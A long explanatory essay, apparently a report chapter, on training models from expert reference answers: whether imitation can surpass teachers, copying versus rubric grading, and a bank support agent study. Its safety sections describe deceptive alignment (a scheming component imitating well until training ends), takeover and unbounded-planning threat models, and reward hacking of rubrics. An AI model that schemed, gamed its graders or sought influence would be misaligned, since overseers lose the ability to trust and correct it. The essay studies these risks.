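In translation, the better targets came from another model. Zhang and colleagues used chess to test whether a model could surpass its teachers by learning only from their work. They trained small models to predict the next move in Lichess games, using only games between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were given no ratings and learned the rules of chess only from written records of games. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

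When the models chose moves in the proportions they had learned, they didn't surpass their teachers, as the ceiling argument predicts. The researchers then lowered the temperature τ, which turns the learned probabilities q into

q_τ(y|x) ∝ q(y|x)^(1/τ).

A temperature of τ = 0.001 raises every probability to the thousandth power, so the model almost always plays its most probable move. At this setting, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500.

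The most likely move is roughly the one that most players would choose, so picking it works like a vote among the model's teachers and removes mistakes that only a few of them make. This also works with a single teacher if her mistakes are random. Suppose a physician faces ten possible answers, knows the right one 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the ten at random. She gives the right answer 64% of the time and each wrong one 4% of the time. A model that gives each answer as often as she does is also right 64% of the time, but a model that always gives its most likely answer is right every time. If she instead gave one outdated answer 60% of the time, that second model would always be wrong.

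The chess results fit this account. At a lower temperature, the model trained on the weakest players found the best move in 29.6% of positions, up from 22.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, probably those where a weak player is likely to blunder.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that players' moves in common positions varied less at higher ratings. Their explanation is that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player is not just a careless version of a 2000 player. The games don't contain what the stronger player knows, so a vote among the players' moves cannot recover it. Where a model does surpass its players, Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors"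 and do not claim to have found evidence of new ideas.

Reference answers offer less opportunity for this than chess games do, because thousands of players have faced the same opening positions, while a developer often buys only one answer per prompt. Even when the mistakes were random, Krestnikov's models favoured correct solutions only modestly. Choosing the most likely word at each step also doesn't always produce the most likely answer, as the example of the surgeons who disagreed about the torn tendon showed. Better experts probably also have a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes in common.

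### Strong students of weak teachers

A base model brings its own knowledge to fine-tuning, and this gives it another way past its teachers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI because they expected that people would one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They let a small model play the part of the human. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They measured success as the share of the gap between the two models that the student recovered:

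recovered share = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% when trained on correct labels, then a score of 75% when trained on the teacher's labels recovers half of the gap.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, mostly yes-or-no questions about subjects such as ethics and common sense, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered from almost nothing to over 40%, depending on how far apart the two models were. When predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, they recovered only about 10%. This last task is the closest to what experts do when they judge answers, so its result matters most to a developer who relies on expert feedback.

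The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, so some of that agreement must have been on wrong labels. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student should match the teacher exactly and gain nothing over it. The ceiling therefore still exists in this setting, and the student does better than its teacher because training stops before the student fully matches it.

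Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers also changed the loss to reward the student for confident predictions, even when these contradicted the label. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovered share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in ability. A developer would have to be sure that the model's answers are better than the expert's, since the same change would make the model more likely to depart from a correct reference.

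Burns and colleagues give two reasons why human teachers may be harder to surpass than small models. A base model is trained on a huge amount of human writing, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's. The training text also already contained human-level work on the tasks they tested, so the weak labels only had to bring out an ability that people had demonstrated. Both reasons apply when the experts are the best in their field and share an error.

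Later theoretical work supports the warning about training for too long. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors and on how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The main constraints on the student are the teacher's quality and the training objective, and too much training makes the student fit the teacher's mistakes. In one setting, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

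### Learning from results

All these routes improve on the experts by using knowledge that some person, or the base model, already had. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that this won't be enough. They wrote that in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, models have already learned most of what human data can teach them, and that new discoveries are by definition not in that data. They want systems to act in the world over long periods and learn from measured results, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam marks, instead of from an expert's opinion of whether an action looks right. In their view, relying on an expert's opinion also limits a model, because it can't learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate.

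This is a good argument against relying on imitation alone for work at the frontier. It is weaker for ordinary professional questions, where a model that avoided the random mistakes of competent physicians would be worth having. Results are also slow and ambiguous in many professions. The patient who asks about warfarin and ibuprofen may take them together and be fine, and training on that result would reward the wrong advice. Models already outscore physicians on some of OpenAI's tests, but those models went through several kinds of training, so the scores don't show which kind made them better than the people who wrote their reference answers.

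### Would a good imitator be safe?

A system that learns from results can find strategies that no person has tried, and some of them may be dangerous. Some researchers therefore see imitation's ceiling as an advantage. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Such a system should never plan to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano also suggests raising the ceiling by copying a person who works with an AI assistant. Physicians who edit a model's draft are a simple version of this, though in HealthBench their edits didn't always improve the draft.

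Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a narrow form of the claim. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they did. An AI that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Training an advanced system to imitate people pushes it towards behaviour indistinguishable from a person's, which doesn't include causing extinction. Anyone who predicts that this training will end in catastrophe therefore needs a detailed account of how it would go wrong.

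The argument covers extinction and little else. People commit fraud and give reckless advice, and a model that imitates them well would too. Even the hostile answers that Betley and colleagues got from their model may have been imitation, for example of villains in its pretraining text. Cohen and Hutter consider a model that comes to believe it is a character in a story about a hostile AI. They reply that a human author can describe such a character's strategy only in general terms, because the author doesn't know how to take over the world.

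Over long sequences of actions, a model could combine many ordinary human steps into a performance that no human achieves. A chess player who blunders on one move in ten gets through 40 moves without a blunder in only 1.5% of games. A model that always picks the most popular move could do it nearly every time, even though each move is one that the players it copies would make. That makes the model more capable, but it also makes the fact that no human has done something less reassuring as evidence that the model can't.

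The loss in supervised fine-tuning also does little to rule out rare actions that no expert would take. Suppose a model imitates its experts perfectly 99% of the time and does something disastrous the other 1%. Its average loss is higher than a perfect imitator's by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. If it does something disastrous only one time in a million, the difference is 0.000001, far too small for a developer to notice in a training run. Cohen and Hutter are right that such a model imitates its experts imperfectly, but training does very little to correct it.

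A small penalty doesn't explain why a model would do anything disastrous. One proposed explanation is deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Training might produce a model with a component that has its own goal. This component would realise that training changes whatever imitates badly, so it would imitate well until training ended and then pursue its goal.

Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, the scheming component would have to believe that its outputs affect the world after the current computation ends. Training selects it only for its contribution to the next prediction, so it has no use for that belief. They accept that it may know a great deal about the world, since predicting people requires this, but deny that it would see itself as acting on the world. Second, the model would also need a component that works out what a human would say. During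 training, the scheming component would only have to let that answer through, which takes no intelligence, so each update would tend to weaken it or repurpose it. It couldn't protect itself, because approving the human answer is the only choice that training doesn't penalize.

They concede that the second reply isn't conclusive. Both replies also depend on training that rewards only accurate imitation. Commercial chatbots usually also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for what their answers achieve. Cohen and Hutter don't claim that such systems are safe, and they consider some other kinds of AI a real danger. So a developer who trains a model on references and then improves it with reinforcement learning can't rely on their argument to show that the model is safe.

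### The robot that copies only the failures

Christiano instead doubts the guarantee because a machine may be unable to do what the human does. In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does. According to Arbital's article, under many natural definitions of "closest", the robot's closest imitation of the person is to knock the blocks over every time.

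Whether that is true depends on how one measures closeness. One measure is the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing in a given trial. Another is the overlap, which adds up the probability that their behaviour has in common. A third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(a‖b) = Σ_y a(y) ln [ a(y) / b(y) ].

It gives different results depending on which set comes first. Treating a slow success as a different action from a fast one, the results are:

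| What the robot does | Same action in a trial | Overlap | KL(robot‖human) | KL(human‖robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 5% | 3.00 | Infinite |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 0.25% | 5% | Infinite | Infinite |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | 0% | Infinite | Infinite |

The claim is clearly right for the first measure and for KL(robot‖human), which is infinite if the robot ever does something the person never does. On overlap, always failing only ties for best with every other policy that fails at least 5% of the time. KL(human‖robot) is infinite if the robot never does something that the person sometimes does. Supervised fine-tuning minimises this version, since its training loss equals KL(human‖robot) plus a constant. This divergence is infinite for every policy open to the robot, so strictly speaking it doesn't favour failure over slow success.

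In practice it does favour failure, because a trained model rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the robot can manage a fast stack once in a thousand attempts, and let p be the share of attempts in which it fails. The loss is then

−0.95 ln 0.001 − 0.05 ln p,

which is finite and falls as p rises. Slow stacking doesn't appear in the formula at all, so the robot gets the lowest loss by failing in the other 999 attempts.

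A language model can write any sentence, so it doesn't face quite this obstacle, but it can lack the knowledge behind the sentence. In the payment example, the model's best available reply was "I can't see your payment date". As with slow stacking, the training loss didn't reward this reply, because no expert ever gave it. Something similar may happen when an expert skips steps in a proof that the model needs. The model would do better to write them out, but training on the reference teaches it to skip them.

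Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that a system will never do anything its user wouldn't, and that users shouldn't want such a guarantee, since they need the robot to stack the blocks slowly. Cohen and Hutter's argument survives this objection because it concerns imitators advanced enough to imitate well, and a robot that drops blocks doesn't threaten humanity. The objection matters more for present-day models, which lack many of their experts' abilities and sources. Christiano sees maximisation as the sensible alternative, for example rewarding the robot according to how well a rater thinks it reproduced the intended behaviour. That gives up part of the safety that made imitation attractive, because the robot may find ways to please the rater that no person would use.

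### When copying decisions also copies planning

An imitator that is too capable could also cause trouble. The AI researcher David Krueger raised this worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People make many decisions by planning, and a flexible model that learns to predict those decisions will probably learn some version of that planning, though probably not exactly the right one. For example, a manager might plan only for the next year, while the model learns to plan in the same way without a time limit. A planner with no time limit has more reason to gather money and influence, which are useful for almost any long-term goal.

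Krueger lists several reasons why this might not happen. The mistakes in the copied process could be harmless, or developers could choose a kind of model that can't plan. If the human has information that the model lacks, the model may also find a very different way to predict the human's decisions. Krueger says he is unsure how important the problem is.

Cohen and Hutter address a somewhat different version of the argument, in which the model learns to pursue a goal in the best possible way because "do X" is a simpler idea than "do X as a human would". They reply that a model has to fit all its training data, and no human in the data secured a goal by first taking over the world. A model capable of taking over the world should also be able to detect that people don't behave that way. If a small change would turn the wrong rule into the right one, training will probably make that change.

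This is a good answer where human and unlimited planning lead to different actions in the training data, because training then penalizes every wrong prediction. It's less convincing where they lead to the same actions. If the references show a manager only in ordinary weeks, both kinds of planner might send the same emails, and the data wouldn't determine which kind the model becomes. The two would act differently only in situations the references don't cover, such as when the model gains access to a large budget.

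The worry therefore applies much more to records of professionals running a project for months, with money to spend and people to persuade, than to a physician's advice about ibuprofen, which involves little planning that a model could copy wrongly. A developer who trains on project records can reduce the risk by including cases in which the expert turns down extra resources, hands over control or stops when the task is finished. A model that plans without limits would then make visible mistakes during training.

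## Is it better to grade answers against a reference than to copy it?

A model trained to copy a reference has to reproduce the expert's words, including statements it can't check. If a grader compares the model's answer with the reference instead, the model can give a correct answer in different words and leave out claims it can't check. Mistakes in the reference still affect the model, because they can lead the grader to mark a correct answer as wrong.

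### How a reference becomes a grade

A program can grade a number or a piece of code, but advice about warfarin needs a language model to grade it. A developer can use the physician's reference for this in several ways. A reply might share few words with the reference, such as "No, the two together could make you bleed badly. Acetaminophen is the better choice, but it can strengthen warfarin, so tell your clinic if you still need it next week."

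The simplest way is to show the grader the reference and the reply and ask for a score from 1 to 10. The reply should do well, since it gives the same advice for the same reason.

A developer can also turn the reference into a rubric, so the reply can meet the criteria without copying the reference's wording. If the reply left out the alternative to ibuprofen, it would lose only the points for that criterion.

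Finally, a grader can split both the reference and the reply into single factual claims. The reference's claims determine what a complete reply should cover. The grader can also check each claim in the reply against the reference or another source, such as a drug database.

Now suppose the physician had wrongly written that paracetamol (the same drug as acetaminophen) has no effect on warfarin. A grader that compares the two texts finds a contradiction and marks down the correct reply. A rubric drawn from the reference may contain the criterion "says that paracetamol doesn't affect warfarin", which the correct reply fails. A claim check counts the false statement as missing from the correct reply, unless somebody has checked the reference against another source. A reply that repeats the mistake therefore scores higher, and reinforcement learning makes such replies more likely. Zhu and Kang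 distinguish this fault from one in the grader, which may fail to recognize that an answer matches a correct reference.

Some methods fall between copying and grading. Gupta and Joshi describe rewards that replace the grader with the probability the model assigns to the reference answer. Like copying, these rewards depend on the expert's exact words.

### The same references as targets, yardsticks and rubrics

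In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells expert data to AI developers, compared several of these methods on the same medical questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on another 1,000. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

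To make a rubric, a stronger model read the reference and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. If criterion j has the weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r = Σ_j w_j c_j / Σ_j w_j.

In the version that did best overall, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10 instead of adding up the weights. The comparison on HealthBench used that version:

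| How the model trained | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grades from 1 to 10, without a reference | 23.9% |
| Grades from 1 to 10, with the reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference | 35.9% |

Grading against the expert answers worked much better than using them as training targets. Turning the answers into rubrics added another four points and about matched the results from the physicians' own rubrics. Rubrics that a model wrote with the reference led to scores roughly four points higher than those it wrote without it.

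HealthBench favours models trained with rubrics, because it scores answers with physicians' rubrics that are similar to the training criteria. Doctors' own answers had also scored poorly on HealthBench, so a model that copied them well would probably score poorly too. On a multiple-choice science test, which has no rubric, training with rubrics also beat training with unguided grades, by up to 7% in relative terms. Gunjal and colleagues describe the advantage of rubrics over grading directly against the reference as small but consistent.

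An example published by Gunjal and colleagues shows how a detail in a reference answer can become a grading requirement. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total deficit of 780 units, then recommends starting cautiously with "about 150". The rubric lists recommending about 150 as an essential criterion. With their weights (1 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall), the seven criteria add up to 5.3. An answer that met all the others but recommended a different amount would score 4.3 / 5.3, or 81%. If 150 is the wrong amount for this patient, training still favours it over the right one.

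Another example has the opposite problem: its reference contains too little. The reference for a question about the solubility of boric acid is a single sentence, which states that the acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric again has seven criteria, but only one, with 19% of the weight, comes from that sentence. The model that wrote the rubric supplied the rest. One of those gives points for explaining the effect of "immulcifiers", a word in the question that is probably a garbled form of "emulsifiers". An expert who approved the reference would not have seen that criterion.

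A rubric also rewards only what its criteria mention. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), graders with the rubric preferred a trained medical model to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts, while graders without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims. Criteria that penalise mistakes should help in principle, but a model may not be able to write them well. Removing these "pitfall" criteria from Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics made no difference to the score.

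### Graders who don't know the answer

A developer could avoid errors in references by letting a strong model grade without one. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how well that works when correctness matters more than style. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people judged whether each answer was correct.

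The researchers then gave five of the same models pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and asked which was right. They measured agreement with the human verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results when GPT-4o was the grader:

| Reference that GPT-4o received | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
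| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a human-written reference, GPT-4o and the other four graders graded well mainly on questions they could answer themselves. Letting a grader answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference is risky for the same reason. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helps when the grader's answer is right, but that a confident grader with a wrong answer penalises replies that may be correct. Developers want expert references mostly for questions that models get wrong, and graders most need references for those same questions.

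The human judges also saw the expert reference. If it contained a mistake, they and the grader might both have followed it, and the study would have counted this as agreement. The figures therefore show that graders can apply a reference much as people do, but may overstate how often the grades are correct.

Krumdick and colleagues also tested wrong references, which people made by editing the expert answers while keeping their style. The graders judged single answers as correct or incorrect. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, their average agreement with the human verdicts was 0.69 with the expert reference, 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference for an unrelated question, and 0.21 with the subtly wrong reference. The wrong references led graders to reject many correct answers. A developer with unreliable references might therefore get more accurate grades by leaving them out,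 at least on questions the grader can answer.

Whether the reference was correct mattered more than who wrote it. Agreement was 0.61 when the references were GPT-4o's own answers and people had confirmed they were correct. Unchecked answers are less reliable, since 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 wrote for the mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

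Graders don't always follow the reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that some graders detected a wrong reference and marked the correct answer as correct anyway. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that many graders relied on their own knowledge instead, even when told to follow the reference. In physics marking, however, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that the clearest fault was following the supplied reference too closely. A grader that overrules references protects the model from an expert's mistakes, but it can also reject an expert's correct answer that contradicts a common belief. For example, a grader that has learned the figure 27% could reject the volunteer's correct answer that dark matter makes up 85% of all matter.

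An incomplete reference causes similar trouble even when everything in it is correct. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) checked 624 grades based on references and found 66 too strict and only 5 too lenient. Most of the overly strict grades occurred because the reference didn't list every acceptable answer. For 26 answers that people judged correct but reference-based grading had marked wrong, graders that saw only the references gave average scores of about 0.3, while graders with facts from a search gave averages of 0.65 to 0.78. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is a reason to check further.

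### Copying first and grading afterwards

A developer can both train a model to copy references and grade its answers against them. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one set of references first as training targets and then for grading. DeepSeek-V3, a strong model, wrote the references by answering 60,000 general prompts for about $40. No human expert wrote any of them, so the study tests the methods but not the quality of experts' answers.

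Shi and colleagues first tested 11 models as graders by having them choose the better of two answers and comparing their choices with people's. Without a reference, the models agreed with people 72.3% of the time. A reference answer from GPT-4o raised agreement to 74.0% when the models got little explanation of how to use it, and to 79.1% when they got detailed instructions. Weaker graders gained the most. A Llama model with eight billion parameters improved from 60.1% to 77.5%, while one with 70 billion improved only from 85.2% to 85.9%.

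They then trained two models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. They first fine-tuned each model further on DeepSeek's answers. Each model then wrote five answers to every prompt and compared them with each other in pairs, using the reference as a guide. Preference training taught it to favour its best answer over its worst. They tested the models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use a strong model to compare answers with GPT-4's.

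| Further training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Preference training only, with a separate reward model | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| Copying only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Copying, then grading by shared words | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Copying, then grading without the reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
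| Copying, then grading with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Copying strong references beat preference training applied directly to the starting model in three of the four comparisons and did slightly worse in the fourth. The comparison partly reflects a difference in information, because only the copying model was trained on DeepSeek's answers, while preference training was limited to choosing among answers the weaker model had written.

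Copying the reference and then grading answers against it worked much better than copying alone. Most of the additional gain came from comparing answers, since the model improved a lot even when it graded without the reference. Seeing the reference added another two to six points. A program that counted words shared with the reference brought much less improvement than a model that judged meaning, especially on AlpacaEval.

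When Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references from a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, copying alone scored 28.7 on AlpacaEval, barely above the starting model. Grading answers against those references afterwards raised the score to 44.4, well below the 73.1 reached with the stronger references. But on Arena-Hard the final score was 58.3, almost the same as with the stronger references.

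Both tests measure which answer a grader model prefers, which is weaker evidence about accuracy. The grading instructions also discouraged anything that went beyond the reference. That helps prevent padding, but a reply could lose marks for including a correct warning that the reference lacked. Grading can therefore pass on an expert's omissions, as copying does.

### Grading only the claims that hold up

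Customer support combines most of the difficulties of using expert references. Staff may answer correctly from a file that the model can't open, as in the example of the payment that arrives on Friday. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, faced this problem when they trained an AI agent for T-Tech. The agent answers questions about a bank's referral programme, in which customers earn a bonus for inviting friends. It can read some customer records and search rules and help pages. It can also ask the customer a question, hand the conversation to staff or send it back to general support.

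The researchers had GPT-5.2 split 2,760 staff replies into 8,680 factual claims and look for each claim in the sources available to the agent. It verified 74.8% of the claims. Only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claim or question, because one unsupported detail was enough to rule out a reply. About half of the unresolved claims involved missing or incomplete customer records. The others came from gaps in the help pages or from unwritten rules, such as when support will respond.

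An unverified claim could still be true. In a manual review, staff mistakes affected at most about 5% of the examples. When the checker was tested on 100 examples, 66% of the gaps it reported were real, and it found 90% of the real gaps. If those rates hold for the whole set, about 18% of the claims lacked full support, rather than 25%. Editors used the reported gaps to add missing rules to the help pages, and developers used them to give the agent better access to records.

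For training, the researchers kept the verified claims and ignored the rest. The reward depends mainly on two quantities. Precision, p, is the share of the agent's own factual claims that the evidence it looked up in that conversation supports. Coverage, c, is the share of the verified staff claims that the agent's answer includes, with a cap if the answer doesn't address what the customer wants. The full reward is

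R = min(1, p(0.3 + 0.7c) + r) × w_rule × w_traj.

Here r is a bonus for reading the relevant help pages. It equals 0.2 × p × q, where q is the share of those pages the agent opened. The factor w_rule falls from 1 towards 0.4 as the agent breaks more service rules, for example by telling one customer about another's bonus. The factor w_traj reduces the reward for very long or badly formed output.

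Suppose four of an answer's five claims have support, and the answer includes two of the four verified staff claims. The agent has read all the relevant pages and broken no rules. Then p is 0.8 and c is 0.5, so the reward is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.16 = 0.68. If the agent drops its unsupported claim, p becomes 1 and the reward rises to 0.85. Naming a payment date that only the staff member could see lowers p and adds nothing to c, so the agent has no reason to invent one. An accurate answer that includes none of the staff claims still earns some reward, which allows for other good ways to reply.

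### What to count in the reward

Stoianov and colleagues reached this formula by trying simpler ones on Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. They tested each version on 500 conversations that the company's old bot had passed to staff. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response met the customer's need and whether each text answer contained a hallucination, which in this study includes distorting the evidence or breaking a service rule.

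| What the reward counted | Answers with hallucinations | Need met |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Coverage of all staff claims only | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| Precision and coverage of verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% |
| Precision and coverage of all staff claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |

The last two rows combine precision and coverage in a harmonic mean, 2pc / (p + c), which is low if either is low. Counting only verified claims reduced hallucinations from 39.1% to 32.5%, but the agent also met the customer's need less often. Rewarding coverage alone was far worse, even with verified claims, because the agent wasn't penalized for adding made-up claims.

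Most of the later improvement came from other changes. The bonus for reading help pages lowered the hallucination rate to 26.7%, a penalty for breaking rules lowered it to 17.2%, and giving precision more weight, as in the final formula, lowered it to 12.3%. Professional assessors then commented on 674 of the agent's answers. The researchers turned the most common complaints into ten specific checks, which lowered the rate to 8.1%. The rate was 8.6% after they added the penalty for long or malformed output. So the agent learned only partly from the staff replies, and much of the rest came from rules and the assessors' criticism of its own answers.

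### Copying staff, copying a model, or neither

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on the staff replies, after having a model rewrite each one to remove the unsupported claims. The resulting agent met the customer's need in only 55.2% of cases. The researchers suggest that deleting a claim can leave a reply that is accurate but no longer answers the question. For example, if the staff member wrote that the bonus would arrive on Friday and explained how to check it in the app, the rewritten reply may include only the instructions for checking.

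They had more success copying GPT-5.5, which used the agent's own tools to handle the same kind of conversations, so it never relied on a file the agent couldn't open. They removed examples with hallucinations and trained on the rest, including the searches that led to each answer.

| Training | Text answers with hallucinations | Conversations that got a text answer | Need met |
|---|---|---|---|
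| None | 68.6% | 72.3% | 89.0% |
| Copying rewritten staff replies | 23.7% | 74.6% | 55.2% |
| Copying GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 60.2% | 80.4% |
| Copying GPT-5.5, then the final reward | 9.4% | 77.0% | 74.2% |
| The final reward only | 8.6% | 88.9% | 71.5% |

The 13.6% for supervised fine-tuning is therefore the result of copying another model, not people. The two leading methods also differ in how often the agent answered. Out of 100 conversations, the agent that copied GPT-5.5 wrote about 60 text answers, of which 8 had hallucinations. The agent that trained only on the reward wrote about 89, and again about 8 had hallucinations. Grading therefore added nearly 30 answers without hallucinations. But the reward-trained agent met the customer's need less often, so some of those additional answers must have failed to meet that need.

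GPT-5.5 graded the agent in both training and the test, so the agent could have learned to score well with that grader specifically. But when three other models did the grading, the agent still had a lower hallucination rate than the one that copied GPT-5.5, although the graders' figures varied widely. The two agents ranked the same way on 500 later conversations.

### The trial with real customers

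In a nine-day trial, the company randomly assigned 19,118 customers to its old rule-based bot, GPT-5.5 or one of three trained agents. Automation is the share of conversations that closed without staff involvement.

| System | Automation | Change in staff time per customer | Conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old bot | 63.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | – |
| Agent that copied GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
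| Agent rewarded for staff style | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| Agent with the final reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

The agent trained with the final reward automated slightly more conversations than the agent that copied GPT-5.5, and it made far fewer critical errors. Assessors who didn't know which system had written each answer found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the reward-trained agent's answers and 5.0% of the copying agent's. This is better evidence than the earlier test because people judged the answers and customers asked the questions. The copying agent did better at meeting customers' needs in the earlier test, but it didn't automate more conversations here.

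The style reward was meant to capture what makes a staff reply helpful. The researchers sorted conversations into 15 common situations and prepared a model answer for each, with blanks for dates and amounts. A grader rewarded the agent for matching the model answer's steps, level of detail and tone. The agent trained this way beat the final agent in 74.2% of the style comparisons that had a winner, but it left much more work for staff. The two agents' rewards also differed in other ways, so style may not explain the whole gap. In a closer comparison, replacing the reward for covering verified claims with one that combined style and attention to the customer's need raised hallucinations from 17.2% to 23.5%, although the agent met the need more often.

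The company then ran the final agent against the old bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations on each side. Automation rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and staff time per customer fell by 30.4%. A closed conversation doesn't prove that the customer got help, but fewer customers came back within 48 hours (28.9%, down from 34.1%). Customer satisfaction scores were slightly lower, though the difference could be chance. This second trial compared complete systems, including the improved help pages and tools, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training method.

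The claim check also can't catch errors in the company's own sources, because it only tests whether those sources support a claim. If a help page gives an outdated deadline and staff repeat it, the false claim counts as verified and the reward encourages the agent to include it. An agent that gave the correct deadline would get a lower precision score.

### When to copy and when to grade

Copying is the better way to start when a model seldom writes anything usable, because reinforcement learning then has few good answers to strengthen. Stoianov and colleagues could skip copying because their starting model could already converse and use tools. Copying also suits references whose form matters and whose facts are all in the prompt, such as discharge summaries with a fixed layout. Copying through supervised fine-tuning also needs no grader, whereas training the support agent on 4,270 conversations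 required grades for about 82,000 attempts.

Grading is the better choice once a model can produce a reasonable answer and its errors are the main concern. It's especially useful when experts know things that the model can't. A developer can remove one unverifiable claim from the reward and keep the others, and the model still has to work out a complete reply. If the developer instead cuts the claim from a target answer, the model learns to reproduce the gap. But the grader needs either a checked reference or a reliable source for the facts. Without either, its grades are least reliable on the hard questions for which developers hire experts.

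For general chatbots, Shi and colleagues' results favour briefly training the model to copy strong references, then grading its answers. The support study's results are less clear. An agent that copied GPT-5.5 before training with the reward met the need slightly more often than one trained only with the reward, but it answered fewer customers and hallucinated slightly more. The researchers suspect that it had picked up GPT-5.5's habits for when to answer or hand over, and that the reward only partly changed them. A developer who copies first should therefore choose targets that show habits worth keeping, and stop copying once the model can write answers that a grader can usefully compare.

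When experts disagree, rewarding a model for matching one of them at random trains it to leave out the minority view. A rubric can avoid this by requiring the answer to present both views, but someone has to add that requirement. If a surgeon's reference answer mentions only one treatment, a rubric based on that answer alone won't require the other.

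## How can wrong and contested references be found and repaired before training?

To find wrong references, a developer could have models pick out the suspect ones and experts check only those. This is cheaper than paying a second expert to redo every answer, which would roughly double the cost.

### How an audit directed physicians' time

MedCalc-Bench is a public set of 11,000 questions that each ask for a medical score or calculation based on a patient's notes. GPT-3.5 matched the notes with questions, GPT-4 extracted the patient's details, and a script calculated the reference answers, so no expert wrote them. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited these answers in three phases. The audit tests a way of finding wrong references, but it can't show how often experts write wrong ones.

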